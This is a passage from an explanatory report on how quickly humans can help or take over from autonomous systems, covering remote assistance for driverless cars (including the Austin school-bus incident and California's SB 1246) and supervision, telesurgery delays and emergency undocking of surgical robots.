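| More than 1.4 | Over capacity | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

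With a large pool of agents, waits stay short until nearly all of them are busy, then rise steeply. An increase from 1.26 to 1.37 requests an hour adds more than 30 seconds to the average wait. By comparison, sending every request to a US centre instead of one abroad would save about 0.2 seconds of round-trip latency.

One event can also make many cars request help at once. If a storm raised the rate to 2 requests per car per hour, 100 requests would arrive each minute and the agents would clear 70. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and the next car to request help would wait more than four minutes.

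In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first asked a remote agent for confirmation. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests had delayed answers, which added to congestion. Solving this problem would have required more agents or letting the cars proceed without confirmation, rather than a faster network.

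### The wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer from an available agent can still be wrong, as in the Austin school-bus incident mentioned in the first section. On the morning of 12 January 2026, the bus had stopped in its lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the NTSB, three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

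Another car passed the bus before the agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No" when asked "is this a school bus with active signals?" The Waymo car then drove on, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and Waymo's agent had no involvement with five of them.

This was a failure of judgement, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not attribute any of it to latency. The bus was showing its signals before the question and after the answer, so even a picture a second old should have shown them. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That remains possible, but no published evidence supports it. The agent was also in the United States, so distance to an overseas centre cannot explain the mistake.

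The NTSB has not explained why the agent got the answer wrong. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents' performance by correctness and handling time, and a target for handling time could encourage them to hurry. But when a car has stopped for a school bus, a wrong answer is much worse than a delay.

The incident also shows a limit of the car's own check. If a car's sensors detect a cyclist in a suggested path, it has independent evidence that the path is unsafe and can reject it. The car has more difficulty checking the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. If no child is in its path, a collision check would not stop it from passing the bus. A safer design could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, or could keep the car stopped while its sensors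 still suggest that the bus's signals are on. Either design would make traffic wait longer.

Waymo's software, as well as its remote staff, contributed to its problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its signals. The company finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

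On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update. The update may still have had an effect, because the cars may have driven more and more people may have been looking for violations. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

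The published totals do not show how many violations followed an agent's answer, so nobody can use them to estimate how often remote staff make mistakes. The safety researcher Koopman noted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that many of the Austin cases came to light because the city's school buses carry enforcement cameras. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

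### Does the car ever depend on a remote person?

The companies argue that remote staff cannot be too late to prevent a collision because preventing collisions is not the staff's job. Waymo told the senator that the car handles braking and evasive action itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's driverless lorries must remain safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox and Motional made similar arguments. The companies design their cars to reach a safe state without help if the link fails.

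This is the only design that could work for urgent manoeuvres. If a pedestrian steps out 2 seconds ahead of a car, an answer that takes "a matter of seconds" will usually come too late. Half a second of network delay would use a quarter of the available time before the agent began to think.

Markey's office replied that the companies' assurances are hard to test without knowing how often the cars need help. It also pointed out that the argument assumes a car can always reach a safe place unaided. It used the Austin incident as its main evidence against the claim that a car will ignore dangerous advice.

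Both sides have a point, because bad advice can make a car's driving less safe even if the car can avoid a collision without help. The Austin car had already stopped safely on its own, but it relied on a person to interpret the scene, and the wrong interpretation led it to do something dangerous.

A stationary car may also need help quickly, because it could be blocking an ambulance or standing in a lane where a lorry could hit it from behind. The low-speed tools at Tesla and Waymo are meant for cars that have stopped in such places. Harm may be minutes rather than seconds away, so the wait for an agent matters far more than the latency of the connection.

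The companies gave several reasons for withholding the number of requests. Waymo called it a trade secret and said the raw number was not material to judging its cars' performance. May Mobility argued that figures from different companies would not be comparable. Those are reasonable objections to ranking the companies, but regulators could still use each company's figures to check whether it has enough staff.

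Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% more recently. This suggests its cars have become better at handling such obstacles. It does not show that requests for help became less frequent overall, because the total number could have risen or fallen.

### New rules for remote staff

California has gone furthest towards regulating response times. Its governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect in July 2028. According to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), companies must track response times and report to the state every quarter. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold US driving licences. A company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if one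 of its cars blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

Earlier versions of the bill set a fixed staffing ratio. One amendment changed it from one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles to one for every five, according to the California Legislature. Even the looser ratio would have required Waymo to have 600 people on duty for its fleet of 3,000, instead of about 70. In Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, opponents called the mandates arbitrary and objected that the bill treated remote assistants like remote drivers, even though the two jobs are very different.

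The opponents were right that a ratio is a crude measure for remote assistance. One agent for 43 cars could be ample when requests are rare and short but far too few in a power cut. A remote driver, however, can safely drive only one car at a time. The summary of the signed law mentions no ratio. A later analysis by the California Assembly described a duty to have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, which is closer to what a waiting car needs. CalMatters' digest of the bill also lists a requirement for enough communications capacity to support the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.

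The quarterly reports could show how long cars wait for an agent, but only if the state counts that wait as part of the response time. An average would hide the surges when waiting is most likely to cause harm, so reporting the slowest responses would be more useful.

There is no equivalent federal standard. Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also announced plans for a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, the latency of their connections and what companies must report. A latency limit would be most useful for remote driving. For remote assistance, a limit on the total time to an answer would also cover the wait for an agent, but it would need a separate accuracy check so that companies did not meet the limit by rushing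 their staff.

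## How quickly can a surgeon correct a robot that is operating?

A driverless taxi that needs help can usually stop and wait, but a surgeon who sees a robot go wrong may have only a few millimetres in which to stop it before it reaches a blood vessel. This problem hardly arises with most hospital robots, because their instruments move only when the surgeon's hands do. It matters for the few that cut or move on their own, and for experimental robots that now operate on animals and, in one trial, on people.

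### How much surgical robots do on their own

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of 49 robots, 42 (86%) worked under the surgeon's continuous control. Four (8%) could carry out a preset task, and the three most autonomous (6%) could also generate a plan for the individual patient. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still gave the same percentages.

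This survey puts the da Vinci at Level 1 because its scale has no Level 0. On the scale in the first section, a robot that only copies the surgeon's movements is Level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems there. The survey also counts robot models rather than operations. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots alone in 2025, according to a company figure that Yee and colleagues cite, so robots that copy the surgeon's hands probably account for more than 86% of operations.

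The more autonomous robots mostly follow a plan that a surgeon has checked. TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. AquaBeam follows a treatment map to remove prostate tissue with a jet of water. Bone suits this approach because it is rigid, so the plan stays valid once the robot has located the bone. Soft tissue shifts when the patient breathes or an instrument touches it, so a plan can be out of date within seconds.

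Reviewers disagree about how to rate such machines. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* rates robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery as Level 4, because the machine carries out the cut itself. Neither rating measures how long a surgeon has to stop a cut that is going wrong.

### How far an instrument travels before it stops

An instrument keeps moving while the surgeon reacts and the robot responds:

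**distance travelled = instrument speed × total delay**

If a surgeon takes 0.25 seconds to react, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 5 millimetres before the surgeon's hand begins to move. It would reach a vessel 2 millimetres away in 0.1 seconds. For the surgeon to stop it within 2 millimetres, it would have to move at no more than 8 millimetres per second.

That calculation allows only for the simplest human reaction and assumes that the robot stops instantly. The arm in the rabbit experiments by Yee and colleagues lagged behind its commands, so it would keep moving after the commands stopped. If it was moving at a steady speed, the extra distance is that speed multiplied by 0.29 seconds, the sum of the arm's initial delay and the time constant of its gradual response. Including the human reaction time raises the multiplier to 0.54 seconds.

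| Total delay | Travel at 50 mm/s | Travel at 20 mm/s | Travel at 5 mm/s | Fastest speed that stops within 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s (simple reaction only) | 12.5 mm | 5 mm | 1.3 mm | 8 mm/s |
| 0.54 s (with the arm's lag) | 27 mm | 10.8 mm | 2.7 mm | 3.7 mm/s |
| 1.5 s (with about a second to judge the movement) | 75 mm | 30 mm | 7.5 mm | 1.3 mm/s |

The first speed in the table is the limit that Yee and colleagues set for their robot. The surgeons whose movements it learned from exceeded that limit, reaching about 110 millimetres per second at their fastest. An instrument near delicate tissue would normally move well below the limit. Braking the motors might also stop the arm sooner than halting its commands would. The 2-millimetre gap is an example, since the real distance changes throughout an operation.

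Slowing the robot gives the surgeon disproportionately more time to respond, because the arm's lag stays the same. At 20 millimetres per second, an instrument 10 millimetres from a vessel reaches it in 0.5 seconds. The arm's lag takes up 0.29 seconds of that, which leaves the surgeon 0.21 seconds, less than a simple reaction takes. At 5 millimetres per second, a quarter of the speed, the instrument takes 2 seconds to arrive and the surgeon has 1.71 seconds to respond, about eight times as long. The approach takes 1.5 seconds longer, which seems a small delay if the robot slows down only near vessels.

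### What delay does to a surgeon's performance

The best measurements of how delay affects surgeons come from telesurgery, in which a surgeon controls the robot from another site. As in remote driving, the relevant delay is the round trip.

Earlier experiments, mostly with stationary targets, had found delays of 200 to 500 milliseconds acceptable. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022) used a target that slid from side to side 12 times a minute with an amplitude of 1 centimetre. If the motion was smooth, the target moved about 3 millimetres in 0.25 seconds at its fastest. Tissue that moves like this can run into a stationary instrument.

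The 34 participants ranged from medical students to surgeons experienced with robots. The delays include the network's round trip and about 50 milliseconds for encoding and decoding the video.

| Delay | Moving sticks with one hand | Passing rings between two hands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 s | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 32.1 s | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 34.1 s | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 42.3 s | 58.7 s |

Dropped objects and other faults rose steeply only when the delay increased from 200 to 300 milliseconds. People seem to stay accurate at first by working more slowly, and to make more mistakes once slowing down is no longer enough. Nankaku and colleagues concluded that a delay of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable. The true effect of delay could be larger than they measured, because participants worked through the delays from shortest to longest and so had the most practice when they reached the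 longest.

The control equation from the second section helps explain the slowdown. Adding 0.3 seconds to a person's own delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the limit on *K*, the strength of correction, from about 6.3 to about 2.9 per second, so the surgeon must correct less than half as strongly. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review that found the same pattern, in which instruments oscillated as they approached a target when delays were longer.

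Other experiments found more lenient limits. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes one in which 16 medical students used a simulator with delays of up to a second. Delays under 200 milliseconds were ideal, 400 to 500 might be acceptable, and 800 or more made surgery quite difficult. These limits may be so lenient because the students scored themselves.

In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, tissue damage appeared at long delays. Unassisted operators tore tissue in 2 of 15 stitches at a delay of 600 milliseconds and in 7 of 15 at 900. With a predictive computer model that compensated for the delay, they tore it in none at 600 milliseconds and in 3 at 900. With so few stitches, the difference in tearing could be due to chance, but overall suture quality also improved.

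Someone supervising an autonomous robot would probably do worse at the same delay. The people in these experiments chose every movement themselves, so they never had to work out the purpose of a movement.

### Operating from another country

In September 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, France. The total delay was 155 milliseconds, according to CancerNetwork, and surgeons in earlier studies had judged up to 330 milliseconds safe. Two surgeons stayed with the patient, ready to stop the robot.

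Dedicated networks have since cut the delay. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 patients in China having prostate or kidney operations to a surgeon on site or one 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. The network's round-trip delay averaged 20 to 48 milliseconds. If the video added another 50 milliseconds, as in the experiment by Nankaku and colleagues, the total stayed just below 100 milliseconds.

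In the telesurgery trial, distant surgeons did about as well as local ones. The estimated success rate was 2 percentage points higher for telesurgery, with a 95% range from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. If the remote system malfunctioned, a surgeon in the operating room could take over at a second console, and any switch to local control counted as a failure. Wang and colleagues wrote that this switch "can be rapid" but did not say how long it takes in their description of the system.

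Longer routes still cause longer delays. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports that a surgeon in Shanghai performed five operations on patients in Kuwait, 7,000 kilometres away. The round-trip delay averaged 167 milliseconds. None of the operations led to complications, although a delay of 150 milliseconds had lengthened the two-handed ring task by 44%. A surgeon experienced in robotic surgery was in the operating room in Kuwait, with clear criteria for when to take over.

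Delays can also rise dangerously above their average. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* describes an operation over a 5G link of only 52 kilometres, in which the delay averaged 140 milliseconds but peaked at 464. At 20 millimetres per second, an instrument travels 2.8 millimetres during the average delay and 9.3 millimetres during the longest. The operation succeeded, but a surgeon who had chosen a safe speed based on the average delay would have had far less margin at the peak.

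Even a robot in the same room can be slow to respond. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a veterinarian operated on a live pig from a new control console. A hand movement updated the robot's target within 8 milliseconds, but the instrument followed about 230 milliseconds behind, mainly because of the arm's own controller. Over the Shanghai–Kuwait link, the same arm would lag by about 0.4 seconds. The system moved the instrument a third as far and a third as fast as the hand, which shortened any overshoot.

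During that operation, the robot stopped responding for 3.7 minutes. Both instruments froze while the console kept sending commands, and the team had to restart the software. The veterinarian could not have steered the instruments during that time, even with instant reactions. Freezing is safer than moving unpredictably, but the instruments stay wherever they were when they froze.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the removal of gallbladders from two live pigs with a remotely controlled humanoid robot. The robot's instruments moved about 156 milliseconds after the surgeon's hand did. A human assistant stood at the bedside, and the team had set conditions for switching to conventional surgery, such as losing a clear view. They never had to switch, but they paused five times for more than three minutes to exchange instruments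 or to move or recalibrate the robot.

### SRT-H and correction by voice

SRT-H, a surgical robot system from Johns Hopkins University, chooses its own movements, whereas in telesurgery the surgeon makes every one. It performed clipping and cutting on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Every 3 seconds, its upper network processes the five latest camera images and outputs the next task, a corrective instruction and a flag that determines which of the two the lower network follows. The lower network then generates about 2 seconds of movement, and the robot carries out part of it.

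To teach the system to recover, Kim and colleagues put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded a person getting it out of them. In one test, the clip applier reached for two tubes at once, and the upper network redirected it to one. The system corrected itself an average of about six times per operation, according to ZME Science.

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of the eight gallbladders. People loaded clips and changed tools during automatic pauses. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive for such a long procedure, but a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. The tissue also did not bleed or move with breathing, as it would in a living patient.

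The same article gives the upper network's accuracy as 97% for the next task, 95% for the flag and 70% for the corrective instruction. The network makes 100 decisions in five minutes, so 95% accuracy implies about five wrong flags. The robot can tolerate many of these because the network decides again 3 seconds later. A later decision can make up for a missed grasp, but it cannot undo a cut.

Axel Krieger, one of the system's developers, told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand. None of the eight operations needed this, so they provide no data on how long a takeover takes.

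A person can also correct SRT-H by speaking to it. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) describes the robot responding to voice commands during an operation and learning from them. The eight tests ran without intervention, so their success rate doesn't measure how well spoken corrections work.

A spoken instruction like "move the left gripper closer to me" takes about 2 seconds to say, and the robot may then have to finish its current chunk of movement before responding. Even with instant speech recognition, an instrument moving at 5 millimetres per second would travel at least 10 millimetres before it changed course. Shorter chunks would reduce the wait, but they can make the movement less stable. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested similar policies and let the robot carry out 20 actions before computing again, a number chosen by experiment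 to balance delay and stability. In an emergency, the surgeon needs a control that interrupts the chunk.

### Polaris: supervised surgery on the human eye

In October 2025, the surgeon Uday Devgan performed the first robotic cataract operations on people, using the Polaris robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. In a cataract operation, the surgeon removes the eye's clouded lens and implants an artificial one. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the ten operations. In the other five, he combined direct control with supervision.

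Polaris combines a 3D camera with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image layers of tissue. Software identifies the parts of the eye in these images and guides the robot's arms. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) says the surgeon sits in the operating room at a "cockpit" with hand controls and a 3D monitor. Devgan could therefore intervene without a long-distance delay, but neither Krader nor the university reports how quickly he could take over from the robot, or which steps it performed on its own.

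None of the ten patients had an adverse event. But only five operations included supervision, so even a fairly common problem might not have appeared.

A supervising surgeon's reflexes offer little protection in the eye, where some structures measure only a few thousandths of a millimetre. In laboratory tests, the robot placed its instrument tip to within 0.053 millimetres. During a simple reaction of a quarter of a second, an instrument moving at just 1 millimetre per second travels 0.25 millimetres, nearly five times that distance. To keep the overshoot within 0.053 millimetres, the robot would have to move at about 0.2 millimetres per second or stop without waiting for the surgeon.

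Devgan compared supervised robotic surgery to driving a Tesla with Autopilot. The Autopilot crashes suggest a weakness in relying on human supervision, because people watch less closely once a machine has proved reliable. Surgeons may stay more attentive than drivers because they have a patient in front of them and a much shorter task, but ten operations are too few to show whether they do.

He also expects that supervising surgeons could one day sit thousands of miles away. A round-trip delay of 167 milliseconds, as on the Shanghai–Kuwait link, would let a robot moving at 1 millimetre per second travel another 0.17 millimetres, about three times its positioning error.

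### Autonomous robots in living animals

In the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues, the same surgeon decided when to hand over control and could take it back. Before each handover, the surgeon placed the instruments and compared six measurements of the starting position with the range in the training recordings. In two of the three operations the robot completed, only four of the six measurements were within range. In all three, the robot worked from the first grasp to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments, so again there was no takeover to time. The surgeon completed the other operation by hand, and all four rabbits survived the following week.

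The cutting phase left little time for supervision. The robot applied electric current for between 3 and 4.6 seconds in each operation. If it had applied the current in the wrong place and a surgeon had taken one second to stop it, the robot would already have delivered between a fifth and a third of the current.

Slower procedures may be easier to supervise. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) describes a robot that steered a thin tube into the pancreatic duct of two live pigs. Its 11 autonomous attempts averaged 223 seconds, while 11 attempts under an operator's control averaged 253 seconds. Those times show that the robot was efficient, but not whether an operator could have stopped it before it damaged the duct.

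Camera control is a less risky place to start, because a wrong camera movement usually makes the surgeon lose the view but does not cut tissue. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot managed the camera throughout complete operations on living subjects, and the reported workload was lower than when a person assisted. The robot in *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) followed the instruments automatically in a live pig, but the surgeon could also move the camera by a handle, without having to find a button or think of a command.

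*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a camera robot that obeys written or spoken-style instructions on an artificial model of the body. The robot obeyed "stop" in all ten trials. The experimenters reported average completion times for the other five instructions but treated timing as not applicable to "stop", the instruction whose delay a supervisor most needs to know. Researchers could measure that delay much as they measure takeover times in cars, by making a robot drift without warning towards a marked vessel in a model and recording how far the instrument travels before the surgeon stops it.

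## What happens when a surgical team must take over from the robot?

Stopping a surgical robot rarely takes long. The surgeon can usually halt the instruments by holding still, and staff can press an emergency stop button. Taking over by hand is much slower, because the robot stands between the team and the patient.

In a typical pelvic operation, the patient lies under drapes in a darkened room, tilted steeply head-down. Three instruments and a camera, each held by a robotic arm, enter the abdomen through ports (short tubes in the abdominal wall). The surgeon sits at a console away from the table, without sterile gloves. To reach the patient, the team has to undock the robot by detaching its arms. Switching to conventional keyhole surgery (laparoscopy) or a large incision to finish the operation is called a conversion.

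The surgeon's distance from the table can also delay the start of a takeover. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, warned that this distance may make surgeons slower to recognize bleeding and make it harder to coordinate with bedside staff.

### An emergency undocking, step by step

No standard protocol for emergency undocking is in wide use, according to Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*. They asked 52 people from ten countries, nearly all of them members of robotic surgery teams, what a team should do. Over several rounds of voting, 37 statements won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. Together they give roughly this sequence:

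1. The surgeon announces an emergency undocking and says whether all the arms must come off or only some.
2. The others repeat the instruction aloud and stop all non-essential work.
3. The bedside staff straighten the instruments, free them from tissue and pull them out. If an instrument has locked onto tissue, they need a manual release tool.
4. They detach the arms from the ports, several at once if enough trained people are present.
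5. Another member of staff drives the robot's cart away while watching for obstructions.
6. Someone at the bedside confirms that the team can reach the patient.

Meanwhile, other team members prepare the instruments for open surgery and the surgeon's gown and gloves. If the patient's heart has stopped, the anaesthetist leads the resuscitation. If the patient is bleeding heavily, a trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon arrives, and the surgeon may skip the full scrub.

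Doing the steps in the wrong order can injure the patient, for example if someone moves the cart while an arm is still attached. Some robots prevent this by disabling the cart's motor until every arm is free. The panel voted only on individual statements, and Ryan and colleagues put them in order themselves. The panel also included no scrub or circulating nurses, who do much of this work. Nobody has yet tested whether the sequence is fast or safe.

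One unresolved problem is who may start the process. The panel wanted the surgeon to declare the emergency and the bedside team to wait for the surgeon's instruction before removing instruments. But in a cardiac arrest the anaesthetist will often know first, and relaying the message through the surgeon takes time. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol by Shah and colleagues that lets the anaesthetist give the order for heart and airway emergencies and the surgeon for surgical ones. That seems the better rule, and the panel may have preferred its own because it had 44 surgeons and first assistants but only two anaesthetists.

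### When the robot is holding a blood vessel shut

Undocking the robot as fast as possible can be a mistake when the patient is bleeding. If a robotic instrument is pressing on a torn vessel, removing it restarts the bleeding. The panel agreed unanimously that the arm holding that instrument should stay in place until the team can control the bleeding another way, either with a laparoscopic instrument or by hand through an incision.

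Shehata, Watkins and Servais (2025), in *Emergency Conversion Preparedness Is Paramount in Robotic Thoracic Surgery*, describe how their hospital switches from robotic to open surgery when a patient bleeds during a lung operation. The surgeon presses on the bleeding point with the robot and announces the conversion. The team makes a small opening between the ribs, at a place marked before the operation, and the bedside assistant pushes a sponge on a long handle against the vessel. The surgeon leaves the console to scrub only after the assistant has taken over the pressure. The team then undocks the robot and enlarges the opening. The camera stays in until the chest is open, because removing it sooner could leave the team unable to see the bleeding.

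If no qualified assistant is available, the surgeon can leave one robotic arm pressing on the vessel and walk to the table. A motionless robot is useful here, but it cannot adjust if the tissue shifts.

### How long teams take in simulations

The most detailed timings come from a hospital in Dresden. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, attached a robot to a training box and a resuscitation dummy in a real operating theatre. Six teams of six took part, three using a da Vinci Xi and three using Medtronic's Hugo. After four or five uneventful minutes, the monitor showed that the patient's heart had stopped pumping.

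Each team went through the emergency three times. After the first run, the trainers introduced a flowchart with five tasks: announce the emergency, turn on the lights, call for help, undock the robot, and reposition the table. The second run took place the same day. The third came three to five months later without warning, and some team members had changed by then.

| Average time | First run | Second run | Third run |
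|---|---|---|---|
| From cardiac arrest to the start of undocking | 18.5 s | 12.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Undocking | 29.7 s | 30.0 s | 33.0 s |
| From cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 s | 46.8 s | 31.8 s |

The teams improved because they started undocking sooner and wasted less time afterwards, and because some began chest compressions before the last robot arms were off. Undocking itself did not get faster. Only a third of the teams turned on the lights in the first run, but all of them did in the third run.

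The slowest run, with a da Vinci, took 106 seconds. Undocking that system never took more than 26 seconds, so the team spent at least 80 seconds on other things.

Detaching the arms is only part of the delay. Undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with the da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with the Hugo, yet compressions began after 48.0 seconds with the da Vinci and 43.2 seconds with the Hugo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In five of the nine Hugo runs, someone started compressions while one or two arms were still attached, between 9 and 34 seconds before undocking ended. It probably helped that the nurse detached three of the Hugo's four arms, which freed the bedside assistant sooner.

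All the instruments were out of the body in those five runs. Hübler and colleagues nevertheless recommended waiting until the robot is completely undocked, because a team can check that more easily than whether any instrument remains inside. The rule guards against a serious injury, but in these runs it would have delayed compressions by up to 34 seconds.

Every team started compressions within two minutes. A large study that Hübler and colleagues cite found that 17.1% of patients survived when resuscitation began that quickly, compared with 14.7% when it began later. Teams would probably take longer in a real emergency than in the simulations. In routine operations, the same staff had taken 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock a Hugo, although they had no reason to hurry. The simulations also involved only six teams, so the effect of the flowchart cannot be separated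 from that of repetition.

Other simulations found similar improvements. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) tested 21 gynaecological surgeons and trainees on a dummy with a bleeding vessel. People playing the rest of the team followed the surgeon's orders, so the test mainly measured how well the surgeon directed them. Timing started when the surgeon recognised the injury and stopped when the abdomen was opened. The table adds earlier results by Patki and Huser, as reported by Hübler and colleagues, and those of Shah's team.

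| Simulation | What was timed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki | Time to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser | Time to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognised bleeding to open surgery | 139 s | 89 s |
| Shah | Emergency undocking | 3 min | 40 s |

If a torn vessel lost half a litre of blood a minute, the patient would lose about 1.2 litres in 139 seconds and 0.7 litres in 89 seconds. The surgeons in that test knew the course was about undocking quickly, so some of the improvement may reflect extra effort. For a future trial, Ryan and colleagues assumed an average of 180 seconds from the announcement to reaching the patient, longer than any of the trained times above.

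These delays have a different cause from delays in cars. A driver has the wheel and pedals within reach, and many drivers in the crash investigations acted too late because they were not watching or expected the car to act. The Dresden teams were trained, in position and watching a monitor that showed the emergency clearly. By the third run they began undocking after about 7 seconds, so starting immediately would have saved only about 7 of the 32 seconds. Clear roles, enough trained staff and regular practice would help such a team more than another alarm. Attention still matters when the problem is harder to see, such as bleeding outside the camera's view.

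### Deciding to give up on the robot

When the robot fails but the patient is stable, the team also has to decide how long to try to repair it. *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues, 2026) describes a hysterectomy in Japan during which a da Vinci X robot shut down. The surgeon had removed the uterus and was checking for bleeding, with one instrument gripping a ligament in the pelvis.

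The team called the manufacturer and tried several times to restore the system. When that failed, they pressed the emergency stop, opened the instrument's jaws with a release kit, removed all the instruments and undocked the robot. The surgeon finished the operation by laparoscopy through the existing openings. The switch to laparoscopy took 26 minutes from the shutdown, and the patient recovered without complications. The manufacturer later traced the fault to a communication error inside the console.

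Kizaki and colleagues did not break down the 26 minutes, but the simulated undockings suggest that detaching the arms took little of that time. Trying to repair the robot was reasonable because the patient's vital signs were steady. With active bleeding, the same attempts could have been dangerous. A team may not know at first whether a restart will work, so agreeing on a time limit before the operation would spare them from deciding under pressure when to stop trying.

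A surgeon may stop using the robot even after it restarts successfully. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a study of nurses at a Brazilian hospital, one nurse recalled undocking the robot after a power failure. The system had restarted, but the surgeon chose open surgery because the robot might become unstable again.

Takeover is easier when a surgeon is already at the bedside. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes a remote prostate operation in which a cable at the patient's end came loose and disconnected the console from the robot. The bedside surgeon took control and finished the last 10 minutes or so of the operation without further trouble.

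### How often surgeons convert

Ryan and colleagues put the conversion rate at about 1% of robotic operations, but the rate depends heavily on the type of surgery. *Conversion Rate for Robotic-Assisted Gynecologic Cancer Surgery* (Scalia and Lau, 2025) reports that surgeons at one cancer centre switched to open surgery in 55 of 2,328 operations (2.4%). A study that Shehata and colleagues cite found that, for removal of a lobe of the lung, the rate was 6.0% with a robot and 11.0% with conventional keyhole surgery. The lower robotic rate does not prove that the robot prevents conversions, because surgeons may choose different patients for each method.

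Most conversions happen for reasons other than a robot malfunction, such as bleeding, difficult anatomy or advanced disease. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. The robot malfunctioned in 1.0% of operations, and malfunctions led to conversion in 0.09%, or about one operation in 1,100. A team could therefore work for years without having to take over from a failed robot, so it needs simulations to stay in practice.

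### What the incident reports show

US manufacturers and hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to extract details from 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, a period with about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The robot did not necessarily cause the deaths. The researchers examined 86 of the death reports by hand and found that reporters attributed half of those deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for many of the others.

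In 1,104 reports, or about one in ten, the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to a non-robotic procedure or reschedule. How often this happened varied greatly with the type of fault.

| Problem | Reports | Team restarted the robot | Team converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 43% | 62% |
| Loss or blurring of the video | 275 | 19% | 53% |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 0.2% | 2% |
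| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 0.2% | 2% |
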